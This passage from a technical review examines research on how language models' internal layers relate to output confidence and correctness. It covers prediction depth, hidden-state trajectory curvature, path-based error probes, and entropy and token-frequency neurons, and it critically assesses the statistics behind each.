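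The finding about confidence is weaker, because the team plotted the average probability of "yes". An average of 0.6 could mean that every answer had a probability of 0.6, or that 60% were a confident "yes" and the rest a confident "no". Noise did push these models towards "no". A move from 0.51 to 0.49 also counts as one flip, just as a move from 0.9 to 0.1 does. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained their lenses on text alone, so some flips in the early layers may come from the lens.

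### Common words settle earlier

How common the answer token is also affects when it settles. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used a tuned lens to follow predicted words through Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each. Words such as "the" and "in" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives around layer 20. The pattern was the same for prediction depth, the layer where a word takes the top place for the last time.

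Frequent tokens probably settle earlier because they are the default when little context is available. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. A final prediction of "the" may match that default almost from the start, while a rare noun has to replace it. To check whether the lens caused this pattern, the team trained one with 1,000 times fewer updates for the most frequent token, but that token still dominated the early layers' predictions.

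A rare token doesn't necessarily need a different computation, though. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a copying task in which a model is given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and has to continue it with D. The team varied how often the tokens appeared in the training data and kept the task the same. In five Pythia models, they searched for circuits, the sets of connections that are enough to do the task. The circuits for rare tokens were larger, but connections found with one group of tokens generally helped with the others too. The team found no reliable evidence that the models use different computations for rare and frequent tokens.

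Token frequency is a possible confounder. Common words like "the" often settle early and are easy to predict, so the depth at which a prediction settles could correlate with confidence across ordinary text, even if depth didn't indicate which of two nouns the model predicts more confidently.

Multiple-choice tests reduce this problem, but a model can still favor one option by default partway through the network. Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B ranks the valid options highest in the first half of the network and then keeps switching between them, somewhat favoring A in the middle layers. On a sentiment task, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. An answer that matches such a default can settle early whether or not the model is confident in it. A careful test would therefore compare answers with the same letter or include token frequency in the analysis.

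### Late settling in long reasoning

In long answers, late settling can even be a good sign. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, studied eight variants of reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. For each generated token, they found the first layer at which the logit lens's distribution had a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions) of at most 0.5 from the final one. They then calculated the share of tokens that first met this threshold in roughly the last 15% of layers.

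Answers with a larger share of late-settling tokens were more often right. The average correlation with accuracy was 0.69, against 0.61 for the best measure of output confidence, self-certainty, which measures how far the token probabilities are from uniform. Late settling had the higher correlation in only 20 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. These correlations look much stronger than Kim and colleagues' partly because they were calculated by sorting the answers into five groups and correlating the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual answers.

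A more practical test generated 48 answers per question, kept the better half according to each score, and took a majority vote. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-120B at its medium setting reached 94.7% with late settling, 87.3% with self-certainty and 92.7% with all 48 answers. Since the AIME has 30 questions, late settling's gain over using all the answers is less than one question. On the science questions, self-certainty did better (76.0% against 74.7%).

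Chen and colleagues' results don't contradict Kim and colleagues', because Chen and colleagues averaged over every token in a long text, while Kim and colleagues looked at one answer letter. In Chen and colleagues' example, function words and set phrases settle early, and results after an equals sign settle late. A high share of late-settling tokens may therefore indicate that a text contains more calculation and less filler, rather than that the model is unsure of its answer.

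### A comparison with softmax that uses the right answer

Even if prediction depth tracks confidence only loosely, the path to the final prediction might help detect errors that top probability misses. *LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project, tested a score based on how a token's rank changes from layer to layer. It reports an AUROC of 0.815 for separating Qwen3-0.6B's correct next-token predictions from its incorrect ones, compared with 0.778 for softmax probability.

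The comparison with softmax is unfair because Rathi's score tracks the rank of the correct next token, which nobody knows when the model is in use. If that token ranks first after the last layer, the prediction is right by definition, so the score contains part of the answer it is supposed to predict. The feature with the most weight was the share of layers in which the correct token was among the top ten. Rathi also fitted the weights on the evaluation corpus. Even with these advantages, the score did much worse than softmax when the softmax probability was between 0.4 and 0.6 (an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.84). A fair version would track the token that the model eventually predicts and fit the weights on separate text.

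### Using all the layers together

Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, made a fairer comparison. Their method, MICE (model-internal confidence estimators), estimates whether a tool call is right. A tool call is a command that a model writes to make other software do something, such as look up a score or delete a file. MICE works as follows:

1. The model writes the tool call, always choosing the most probable token.
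2. The logit lens turns each intermediate layer's hidden states into a draft of the same length.
3. A separate language model scores how similar each draft is to the final call. A 32-layer model gives 31 of these scores.
4. A small classifier combines the scores with the raw confidence, which is the product of the token probabilities without the formatting tokens. It outputs the probability that the call is right.

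The team trained the classifiers on 1,500 examples covering 50 tools and tested them on 750 others, with three Llama models. They scored each method by the value of its decisions. A correct call earns 1, no call earns 0 and a wrong call costs $c$. If a call has probability $p$ of being right, making it pays off when

$$p - (1-p)c > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with a penalty of 9 it is 0.9. The table gives the average value per example over all thresholds. Never calling a tool would score 0.

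| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence, recalibrated | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| Logistic regression, confidence only | 0.120 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| Logistic regression, confidence and layers | 0.125 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Random forest, layers only | 0.129 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Random forest, confidence and layers | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.095 |

The layer scores clearly helped tell right calls from wrong ones, but calibration was no better than after recalibrating the raw confidence (an error of 0.040 against 0.039 for Llama 3 8B). A random forest, which averages many decision trees, used the scores better than logistic regression, which can only add up weighted features. With a penalty of 9, recalibrated confidence did no better than never calling a tool, while the random forest still gained 0.024 per example with Llama 3 8B.

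Confidence was still the most important feature in the Llama 3 8B classifiers, about three times as important as any other in the random forest. No layer's similarity score was very useful by itself, since right and wrong calls had only slightly different scores.

Many weak features together can improve noticeably on top probability alone. Suppose top probability has an AUROC of 0.80 and another feature has 0.60. If both follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, and are independent within each group, the best combination reaches only 0.81. Under the same assumptions, adding 31 features with an AUROC of 0.55 each would raise 0.80 to 0.86. Real layers fall well short of this because neighbouring layers produce similar drafts, so their information overlaps. A feature can also overlap with confidence itself. In the two-feature example, a correlation of 0.3 within each group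 would reduce the gain to zero.

A feature that predicts nothing by itself can also help by correcting another feature. Token frequency might do this for prediction depth, since a classifier that uses both can give late settling less weight when the answer is rare and more when it is common. With the same bell curves, adding a feature with an AUROC of 0.50 to one with an AUROC of 0.80 would raise the combined AUROC to 0.83 if the two features had a correlation of 0.5 within each group.

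A classifier with many features can also learn patterns that hold only for its training data. Subramani and colleagues tested this by holding out each of the 50 tools in turn and training on the other 49. MICE lost its advantage and did about as well as recalibrated confidence. The comparison slightly favours recalibrated confidence, because the recalibration was trained on all 50 tools. But the similarity scores depend on the text of the call, so the forest may have partly learned which tools the model tends to get wrong.

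## Does the shape of the path through the network predict confidence?

Prediction depth depends on which lens is used. Other methods work without a lens and measure the shape of the path that the hidden-state vectors form, such as how sharply it turns or how directly it reaches its end.

The hidden states of a forward pass form a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Papers use "trajectory" both for a path along a row, which follows one layer across the tokens, and for a path up a column, which follows one token through the layers. The shape of the first depends on how the text unfolds and the shape of the second on how the network builds a single prediction, so a finding about one doesn't carry over to the other.

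### Turns from one token to the next

King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, measured how sharply a model's internal path bends from token to token and compared this with output confidence. They borrowed from vision research the idea that a system that has to predict what comes next may arrange its internal states so that a sequence follows a nearly straight line, which is easy to extend. Hosseini and Fedorenko had already found that language models straighten sequences, most strongly in the middle layers. If models predict by extending the line, they should be less certain after a sharp turn.

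Let $x_k$ be the hidden state at token $k$ in some layer. The step to the next token is $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$, and the curvature is the angle between two successive steps:

$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}\right)$$

Three points in a plane are enough to try it out. Each step here has length 1, so the dot product of two steps is the cosine of the angle between them.

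| Points | Steps | Dot product | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) | (1,0), (1,0) | 1 | 0° |
| (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) | (1,0), (0,1) | 0 | 90° |
| (0,0), (1,0), (0,0) | (1,0), (−1,0) | −1 | 180° |

Contextual curvature is the average of the last three turns, which together span five tokens. Longer windows didn't improve the predictions. Unrelated random points in a space with many dimensions produce turns of about 120 degrees, because each step tends to partly reverse the one before it. A path can therefore be straighter than chance and still turn sharply at every token.

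King and colleagues tested whether contextual curvature predicts next-token entropy in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and Pythia-2.8B (32 layers), using narrative passages and 5,815 short sentences. In both models, average curvature fell from the early layers to a minimum in the middle (around layer 23 in GPT-2 XL). Curvature correlated most strongly with entropy near the same layers, at about 0.15. As the team expected, predictions were less confident where the path turned more sharply.

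A correlation of 0.15 is weak, with curvature accounting for about 2% of the variation in entropy. If the two quantities followed a joint bell curve, then of two randomly chosen tokens, the one with the sharper recent turns would have the higher entropy about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. King and colleagues point out that curvature reduces a path through thousands of dimensions to a single number. Still, in the layers where the path was straightest, curvature predicted entropy better than the length of the hidden states or the size of the steps did.

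Surprising words might explain the correlation if they both bend the path and leave the model unsure what follows. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports a result that makes this less likely. Barenholtz fitted a straight line to the hidden states of three successive words in the smallest GPT-2, extended it by one step, and measured the distance from that point to the next word's state. Across about 10,000 words of stories, this distance had a correlation of only 0.044 with surprisal, the negative log of the probability the model gave the word. The comparison is indirect, because Barenholtz measured a distance rather than an angle, and because surprisal, unlike entropy, depends on which word came next.

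The link between curvature and entropy develops during training. King and colleagues examined versions of Pythia-2.8B saved during a training run of 300 billion tokens. In the first 0.07% of training, paths turned sharply in every layer and curvature barely predicted entropy. At about 0.7%, or two billion tokens, curvature dropped in the early and middle layers and the correlation rose steeply, then continued to strengthen. So the link isn't a by-product of the architecture. But a model learns many things at once during this period, so the simultaneous changes in curvature and correlation are only weak evidence that straight paths produce confident predictions.

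### Bending the path on purpose

For stronger evidence, King and colleagues changed the hidden states directly. At a middle layer (21 in GPT-2 XL and 11 in Pythia), they added a small vector to one token's state, a fifth as long as the step to the next token. They then ran the remaining layers and recorded how curvature and entropy had changed. They did this 300 times per token, drawing the direction of the push from one of five sets:

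- **Full space:** any direction at all.
- **Random subspace:** directions within a randomly chosen plane.
- **Activation subspace:** directions within the plane where hidden states in general vary most.
- **Trajectory subspace:** directions within the plane where the steps of this particular text vary most.
- **Planar subspace:** directions within the plane of the two most recent steps.

Curvature and entropy were reliably related only for pushes in the trajectory and planar subspaces. Entropy tended to rise when these pushes increased curvature, and planar pushes had the strongest effect. King and colleagues conclude that entropy responds to curvature along the path but not to curvature in arbitrary directions.

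Part of this contrast would probably appear in any model, however it used curvature. A small push changes the latest turn almost entirely through the part of the push that lies in the plane of the last two steps. In the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL, a random vector typically has only about 3.5% of its length in a given plane. The rest of the push can still change entropy, which obscures the relationship between entropy and curvature. If the correlation were 0.3 for pushes within the plane, and entropy were no more sensitive to that plane than to any other, small pushes in random directions would give a correlation of about 0.3 × 0.035, or 0.01, in the same model. King and colleagues reweighted their samples so that all five sets had similar changes in curvature, but this doesn't remove the other effects of a random push.

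The positive correlation within the plane is better evidence, because geometry alone doesn't determine its sign. It still doesn't prove that the angle matters. Each step is the difference between two tokens' hidden states, so pushing along a step adds some of one token's information and removes some of another's, which could change entropy regardless of the angle.

The effect also depended on the layer. It was negligible in early layers and reversed in late layers of Pythia, where planar pushes that increased curvature lowered entropy. These late pushes also scrambled the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so King and colleagues regard the reversal as a sign of general disruption. Pushes in the middle layers left the ranking largely intact.

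In a final experiment, the team trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on 100 million tokens. They penalised curvature in layers 7 and 8 in some models, rewarded it in others, and did neither in the rest. The models with straighter paths had slightly lower entropy on all three test sets, and those with more curved paths had higher entropy on two of the three. The team compared the models only on sentences where training had moved curvature in the intended direction, which made them more likely to find an effect.

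Prediction error on held-out text was about the same in all three groups, so straighter paths made the models a little more confident but no better at predicting text. King and colleagues didn't test whether the extra confidence was justified or measure whether answers were correct. Their two main models date from 2019 and 2023 and are small by current standards, so it is unclear whether the relationship holds in larger models or in models trained to follow instructions.

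### The path across layers

Eusebi and colleagues studied the other kind of path, from layer to layer at the last prompt token. They didn't use the full hidden state. Their path is the running sum of the MLP contributions,

$$s_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} m_k$$

where $m_k$ is what the MLP in layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. They chose the MLPs because earlier research had linked them to the recall of facts. This leaves out attention, although in the Olmo model from the first section a single attention head brought in the choice of answer.

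The team describes the path with eleven features per layer, in four groups. For the two-step path that illustrated the drift ratio in the section on recording features, with contributions of (3, 0) and (0, 4), they have these values:

| Group | Features | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Depth distribution | Size of each contribution relative to the average | 0.86, then 1.14 |
| | Share of the path covered so far | 0.43, then 1 |
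| Local shape | Cosine between successive contributions | 0 |
| | Curvature (1 minus that cosine) | 1 |
| | Cosine between a contribution and the sum before it | 0 |
| Relation to the endpoint | Cosine between the running sum and the final sum | 0.6, then 1 |
| | Cosine between a contribution and the final sum (counted twice) | 0.6, then 0.8 |
| | Size of that cosine if negative, otherwise 0 | 0, then 0 |
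| | Share of a contribution at right angles to the final sum | 0.8, then 0.6 |
| Efficiency | Length of the running sum divided by the path so far | 1, then 0.71 |

The features overlap heavily. Two are numerically identical, as the paper acknowledges, and four of the five endpoint features depend on a single cosine. However, the probe receives every feature at every layer, which makes 320 numbers for a 32-layer model after dropping the duplicate. It also receives each of these numbers multiplied by the top probability, for a total of 640 inputs. The probe is a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero.

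This probe predicts errors, not output confidence. It is trained on answers labeled right or wrong, whereas top probability requires no labels. Top probability is also one of the probe's inputs, so the method supplements output confidence.

The tests covered nine instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each of the five benchmarks had 10,000 four-option questions, of which the team kept 20% for testing. The probe had a lower (better) AURC than top probability in 41 of the 45 model-benchmark combinations. The table gives the reduction in points, where one point is 0.01 of AURC.

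| Benchmark | Task | Median reduction | Range over nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 2.0 | −0.2 to 21.8 |
| CosmosQA | Reading comprehension | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.8 |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense inference | 1.7 | 0.3 to 5.3 |
| HaluDial | Choosing a reply in a dialogue | 5.4 | 3.9 to 11.5 |
| HaluSum | Choosing a summary | 16.5 | 9.7 to 21.1 |

The headline gain of almost 22 points comes from Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, where AURC fell from 50.5 to 28.7. An AURC of 50.5 means an average error rate of about one half, so top probability performed very badly there. The probe generally helped most where top probability was worst. The median gain over all 45 combinations was 3.3 points.

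These gains could come from the shape of the path or just from training on labels. Eusebi and colleagues also trained a classifier on the hidden states from every layer, using the same labels. In their full results, that classifier had a lower AURC than the path probe in 35 of the 45 combinations, although the difference was within one point in 14 of those 35. The classifier had the lower AURC in all nine combinations on HaluSum, the benchmark where path features improved most on top probability. The advantage of the path features is that a person can see what each one measures.

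The study doesn't compare the path probe with a classifier trained on the same labels using only the four option probabilities and the chosen letter. That classifier would be a fairer baseline than raw top probability. For example, if a model tends to pick A when it can't work out the answer, the classifier could learn to assign lower confidence to A, while raw top probability can't adjust for that tendency.

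It does compare answers of similar confidence. Within most bands of top probability, top probability itself had an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.6, which is almost inevitable because the answers in a band all have nearly the same score. The probe did better in nearly all the bands, which shows that it captured information that top probability lacked.

The patterns seem specific to each task. On HaluSum, Qwen2.5-14B's errors were associated with large MLP contributions in the last quarter of the network. On CosmosQA, the pattern was weaker and spread over many layers, with errors linked most strongly to sideways movement in the middle layers. The team fitted a separate probe for each model and benchmark. When the probe was trained on four benchmarks and tested on the fifth, it beat top probability in only some combinations.

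### Path scores for longer answers

Several related methods score whole answers, often with written-out reasoning. All of them predict correctness.

Chain-of-Embedding, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, needs no labels. It averages the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at each layer, which gives one path across layers per answer. Its simpler version is

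$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{\lVert h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell\rVert}{\lVert h_L-h_0\rVert}-\frac{\angle(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})}{\angle(h_0,h_L)}\right)$$

where $\angle$ is the angle between two vectors as seen from the origin. The first term measures how roundabout the path is. Summed over the layers, it is exactly the inverse of the drift ratio. In Qwen2-7B, right answers took more roundabout paths than wrong ones but changed their angle less.

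A second version combines the same two quantities as complex numbers, to limit the influence of extreme values. Averaged over seven models, its AUROCs were between 0.64 and 0.75 in four subject areas, compared with 0.54 to 0.65 for top probability. The two versions can give very different results. On mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, the second version scored 0.77, while the simple one scored 0.38, which means it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones.

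*CoT-Kinetics* (Bi, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score, also called CoT-Kinetics, that averages over the reasoning tokens in the same way. It adds up the length of each step between layers and the size of the change from one step to the next, then subtracts a multiple of output entropy, so higher output confidence directly raises the score. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Bi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces GeoR, which also combines first- and second-order changes across layers and uses cross-entropy to adjust for the difficulty of the question. The team reports better results with GeoR than with earlier methods on eight reasoning models and seven benchmarks.

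TRACED, by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, follows the path across tokens in the final layer. It first uses labelled examples to find eight dimensions in which right and wrong reasoning move differently. Within those dimensions it measures displacement, which is the distance from start to end divided by the number of tokens, and average curvature. Jiang and colleagues also retested two of the label-free path scores. These are the average AUROCs over their four models and six benchmarks:

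| Score | Learns from labels? | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | no | 0.55 |
| CoT-Kinetics | no | 0.57 |
| Chain-of-Embedding | no | 0.61 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | yes | 0.71 |
| TRACED | yes | 0.74 |

The two label-free path scores were only slightly better than top probability, and in some combinations they fell well below chance. The larger gap is between methods that use labels and those that don't. With labels, a simple linear probe performed almost as well as TRACED without measuring any path.

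Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, give a reason why such simple probes can do well. They gave three models matched factual and hallucinated answers and compared the average hidden states of the two groups. A linear probe on one layer separated the answers with an AUROC of 0.952. When they removed the single direction connecting the two averages, detection fell to chance (0.499). In this setting, the position of a hidden state is enough to identify most wrong answers, regardless of the path that led to it. But the models only read these prepared answers, and recognising false text may be easier than detecting a model's own mistakes.

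*Trust in One Round* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents Structural Confidence, a method that scores GPT-4o's answers using the hidden states of a different model. Outsiders can't record GPT-4o's own hidden states, so the team feeds each question and answer into BERT, a small text-reading model, and measures the path across tokens in BERT's last layer. A classifier trained on correctness labels turns 70 features of that path into a score.

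A classifier using only the path features had an AUROC of 0.573 on the fact-checking set FEVER, 0.460 on the scientific claims of SciFact and 0.543 on biographies. A classifier using a general-purpose numerical summary of the text reached 0.682 on FEVER, and adding the path features raised this only to 0.683. BERT's path can reflect GPT-4o's uncertainty only where it shows in the wording, so we can't tell from these results whether GPT-4o's own path predicts its confidence.

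### Does a smooth path mean a confident model?

Yang and colleagues hypothesize that confident predictions have smooth paths and uncertain ones have irregular paths. Jiang and colleagues likewise interpret high curvature as hesitation. In CoT-Kinetics, Bi and colleagues make the opposite assumption for paths across layers. They interpret larger changes between steps as active correction of the reasoning, so these changes raise the score.

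The disagreement is partly about what counts as smooth. The points (1,0), (1,1) and (1,2) lie on a straight line, so their curvature under King and colleagues' formula is zero. Chain-of-Embedding measures each point's direction from the origin, so it gives angles of 45 and about 18 degrees between successive points. CoT-Kinetics can also penalise or reward a straight path, depending on the lengths of its steps. It counts two steps of lengths 1 and 3 in the same direction as a bend, because they differ by 2.

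TRACED's curvature has a different problem. For velocity $v$ and acceleration $a$ (the change from one step to the next), it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\sqrt{\lVert v\rVert^2\lVert a\rVert^2-(v\cdot a)^2}}{\lVert v\rVert^3+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Jiang and colleagues describe this as independent of scale, but it isn't. A right-angle turn between two steps of length 1 has a curvature of 1, and the same turn with steps of length 2 has a curvature of 0.5. Longer steps therefore reduce curvature and increase displacement at the same time. The finding that right answers have low curvature and high displacement could partly be a finding about step length.

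Answer length also affects displacement per token. A random path with steps of length 1 typically ends about 10 from its start after 100 tokens and about 20 after 400, so its displacement per token falls from 0.10 to 0.05 although the kind of movement hasn't changed. If wrong answers tend to be longer, they will seem to make less progress. For this reason, *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* removes the effect of length before it compares paths. Jiang and colleagues partly controlled for length in one model by grouping problems by the number of reasoning steps required, and TRACED's AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.78.

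For paths across tokens, there is weak evidence that smoother paths go with higher confidence. Only King and colleagues compared the shape of the path directly with output confidence, and they found a small effect in that direction. For paths across layers, there is no consistent pattern. Wang and colleagues found that right answers took more roundabout routes. In Eusebi and colleagues' HaluSum probe, an efficient path counted towards a right answer, but late contributions that pointed in the same direction as earlier ones counted towards an error, even though both features could be described as smoothness. The probe's weights are hard to interpret individually because the features overlap, but they don't support a simple rule linking smoothness to correctness.

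A smooth path could also indicate confidence without indicating accuracy. To separate the two, researchers have to compare answers with equal output confidence. Simple activation statistics have not predicted accuracy in such comparisons. In the pair of equally confident MMLU answers from Eusebi and colleagues, the wrong answer's path was unusually straight through much of the second half of the network.

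## Which parts of the network raise or lower confidence?

The shape of the hidden state's path doesn't show which components set output confidence, so researchers change components one at a time and record how the output probabilities change. The clearest results are from the last layer, where a few neurons can lower a model's confidence with almost no effect on what it predicts.

A neuron here is one of the numbers between the two matrices of an MLP. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which the MLP multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream.

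### Entropy neurons

Some last-layer neurons in GPT-2 have unusually large output vectors and yet hardly change any token's logit relative to the others. Training penalises large weights, so neurons that keep them are probably useful for something. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out what these "entropy neurons" do:

1. The neuron adds a long vector to the residual stream.
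2. This vector points in directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores, so it contributes next to nothing to any logit.
3. It still makes the hidden state longer, and the final normalisation divides by that length.
4. The rest of the hidden state shrinks in the division, and all the logits shrink by the same factor.

If $w$ is the neuron's output vector, $a$ its activation and $h$ a hidden state at right angles to $w$, the logits are proportional to

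$$\frac{W_U(h+aw)}{\lVert h+aw\rVert} \approx \frac{W_U h}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2 + a^2\lVert w\rVert^2}}$$

The table applies this to the corn question, whose logits were 4, 2 and 0.

| Length of added vector (hidden state = 1) | New total length | Logits | Top probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 3.58, 1.79, 0 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.83, 1.41, 0 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
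| 1.73 | 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The ranking never changes. Halving the logits takes a very long vector, though, and a modest one has only a small effect on confidence.

Stolfo and colleagues ranked 768 directions in GPT-2 Small's hidden states by how strongly the unembedding matrix responds to them, and found almost no response to roughly the last dozen. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those. Such directions are surprising because the hidden states have only 768 dimensions to encode scores for 50,257 tokens. Dropout, a training technique that randomly sets numbers to zero, may help create them. Of two otherwise identical small Pythia models, the one trained with dropout responded more weakly to its lowest-ranked directions.

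To test whether the effect really runs through the normalisation, the team ablated neurons one at a time, which here means holding a neuron's activation at its average. They did this in two ways on 25,600 tokens of web text. First they let the normalisation respond to the new length, which gives the neuron's total effect. Then they kept the divisor at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect on the logits. They measured both as the average absolute change in loss, the negative log of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The share that depends on the normalisation is

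$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

So if ablating a neuron changes the loss by 0.010 in total, and by 0.002 with the divisor fixed, the share is 80%.

The two effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but they differed substantially for the six entropy neurons, where around 80% of the effect depended on the mechanism above. The share was similar in Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B, so most of what these neurons do in those models doesn't depend on that mechanism.

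### Why a model would keep them

Confident mistakes add heavily to the loss, so training may keep neurons that lower confidence. In the corn example, halving the logits raises the loss by 0.26 if A is right and lowers it by 1.74 if C is right. If the answer were always A or C, halving the logits would lower the average loss as long as C was right more than about 13% of the time.

Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern in one of GPT-2 Small's strongest entropy neurons. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average, loss fell slightly where the model had been right and rose sharply at some tokens where it had been confidently wrong. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B behaved similarly.

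Repeated text can activate such a neuron. One experiment used passages of 100 tokens, each pasted in twice. On the second copy, the model can continue the repetition, and its entropy falls. Capping the same neuron during the second copy lowered entropy by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Its activity depends on induction heads, which are attention heads that find the earlier occurrence of a token and copy whatever followed it. Redirecting three of these heads to the first token of the text made the neuron nearly as inactive as it had been on the first copy.

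### Token-frequency neurons

The same study describes a second group, token-frequency neurons, which move the output towards or away from the distribution of tokens in the training text. Without information about the context, a model does best by giving each token a probability equal to its share of that text. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, higher-entropy outputs were closer to this distribution (by KL divergence).

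Part of that link is unavoidable. An output that puts 99% of its probability on one token leaves almost nothing for the thousands of others, so it must be far from the frequency distribution. But high entropy doesn't guarantee closeness to that distribution. The highest-entropy output gives every token the same probability, which is much more than rare tokens have in the frequency distribution.

Token-frequency neurons directly change each token's logit in proportion to the log of that token's frequency. Unlike pure rescaling, this can change the tokens' ranking. For example, if one token is 100 times as common as another, adding half the natural log of each token's frequency to its logit raises the common token by 2.3 relative to the rare one. The common token would then overtake the rare one even if it had been behind by 2.

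Stolfo and colleagues identified these neurons by comparing two ablations, this time holding constant the part of the logits that follows token frequency. One neuron they examined closely unexpectedly lowers Pythia's confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Pythia on average predicts common tokens even more often than they occur, so suppressing them moves its output towards the true frequencies.

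### Replications in newer models

Researchers found both groups of neurons in 2024, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Later studies have looked for the entropy neurons, or the directions they write to, in newer models.

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) reports neurons of this type in the last layer of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B. Fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the layer's neurons were of this type. In Llama-3-8B, their output vectors were shorter than those of other neurons, so the argument that large weights must be useful doesn't apply to that model.

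The researchers tested how entropy neurons affect answers to prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy" from the prompt, answer "France" from memory or say something else. When they ablated 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the "something else" answers became copies, compared with 0.3% when they ablated random sets of neurons. Of the answers from memory, only 0.4% became copies, compared with 0.2% for the random sets. In Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, ablating entropy neurons changed more answers than ablating about 99% of the random sets did. That figure was only 91% in Mistral-7B and 92.5% in Pythia-1.4B, which is weak evidence that entropy neurons have more effect than other neurons in those two models.

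Rescaling alone also can't explain these changes. Llama-3-8B's final normalisation adds no constants, so shrinking all the logits together leaves the top token in place. If an answer changes, the neurons must still have some direct effect on the logits, and the top two answers were probably almost tied. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the neurons exist in newer models than that they affect confidence.

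*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) provides stronger evidence for the mechanism. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, whose entries are called latents. Most latents are active on few tokens, but some are active on more than 10% of tokens, and the paper calls these "dense". Researchers had suspected that dense latents were an artifact of SAE training.

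In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, only 0.4% of latents lined up noticeably with the ten directions that the unembedding matrix ignores most, and three quarters of those latents were dense. Removing the direction of one pair of latents lowered output entropy, and the effect was much smaller when the team froze the normalisation divisor. The same test gave a similar result in 2024, but this time the team didn't choose any neurons in advance. Other latents in the ignored directions had almost no effect on entropy, so those directions probably serve other purposes too.

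The two latents in the pair point in nearly opposite directions, so together they measure position along a single line. That position correlates strongly with output entropy, so it tracks output confidence. This is unsurprising in the last layer, because the position feeds directly into the final divisor.

Most language models get further training after their initial training on text, and this post-training often changes how confident they are. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar weights. It concludes that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. The evidence doesn't establish this, because neurons with unchanged weights can still become more or less active if earlier layers have changed.

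### How much confidence do these neurons account for?

Nobody seems to have measured this directly. The 80% figure for GPT-2 Small is a share of each neuron's own effect, which could be small, so it doesn't answer the question. The 70% drop in entropy is a maximum, for repeated text.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring this mechanism's effect by removing it. They replaced the divisor in every normalisation step of the GPT-2 models with a constant and trained the models briefly to adapt, so that a longer hidden state no longer shrinks the logits. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss before this change but had no effect on it afterwards.

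After Baroni and colleagues changed the normalisation in every layer of GPT-2 Medium and trained the model further, the average entropy of its output fell 12%, from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. The loss on ordinary text rose only slightly. We can't attribute the whole drop in entropy to entropy neurons, because the new normalisation affected every layer and the extra training may also have contributed. Baroni and colleagues think the overconfidence is too large for these neurons to be the only cause. If they are right, the neurons account for a modest part of this model's uncertainty.

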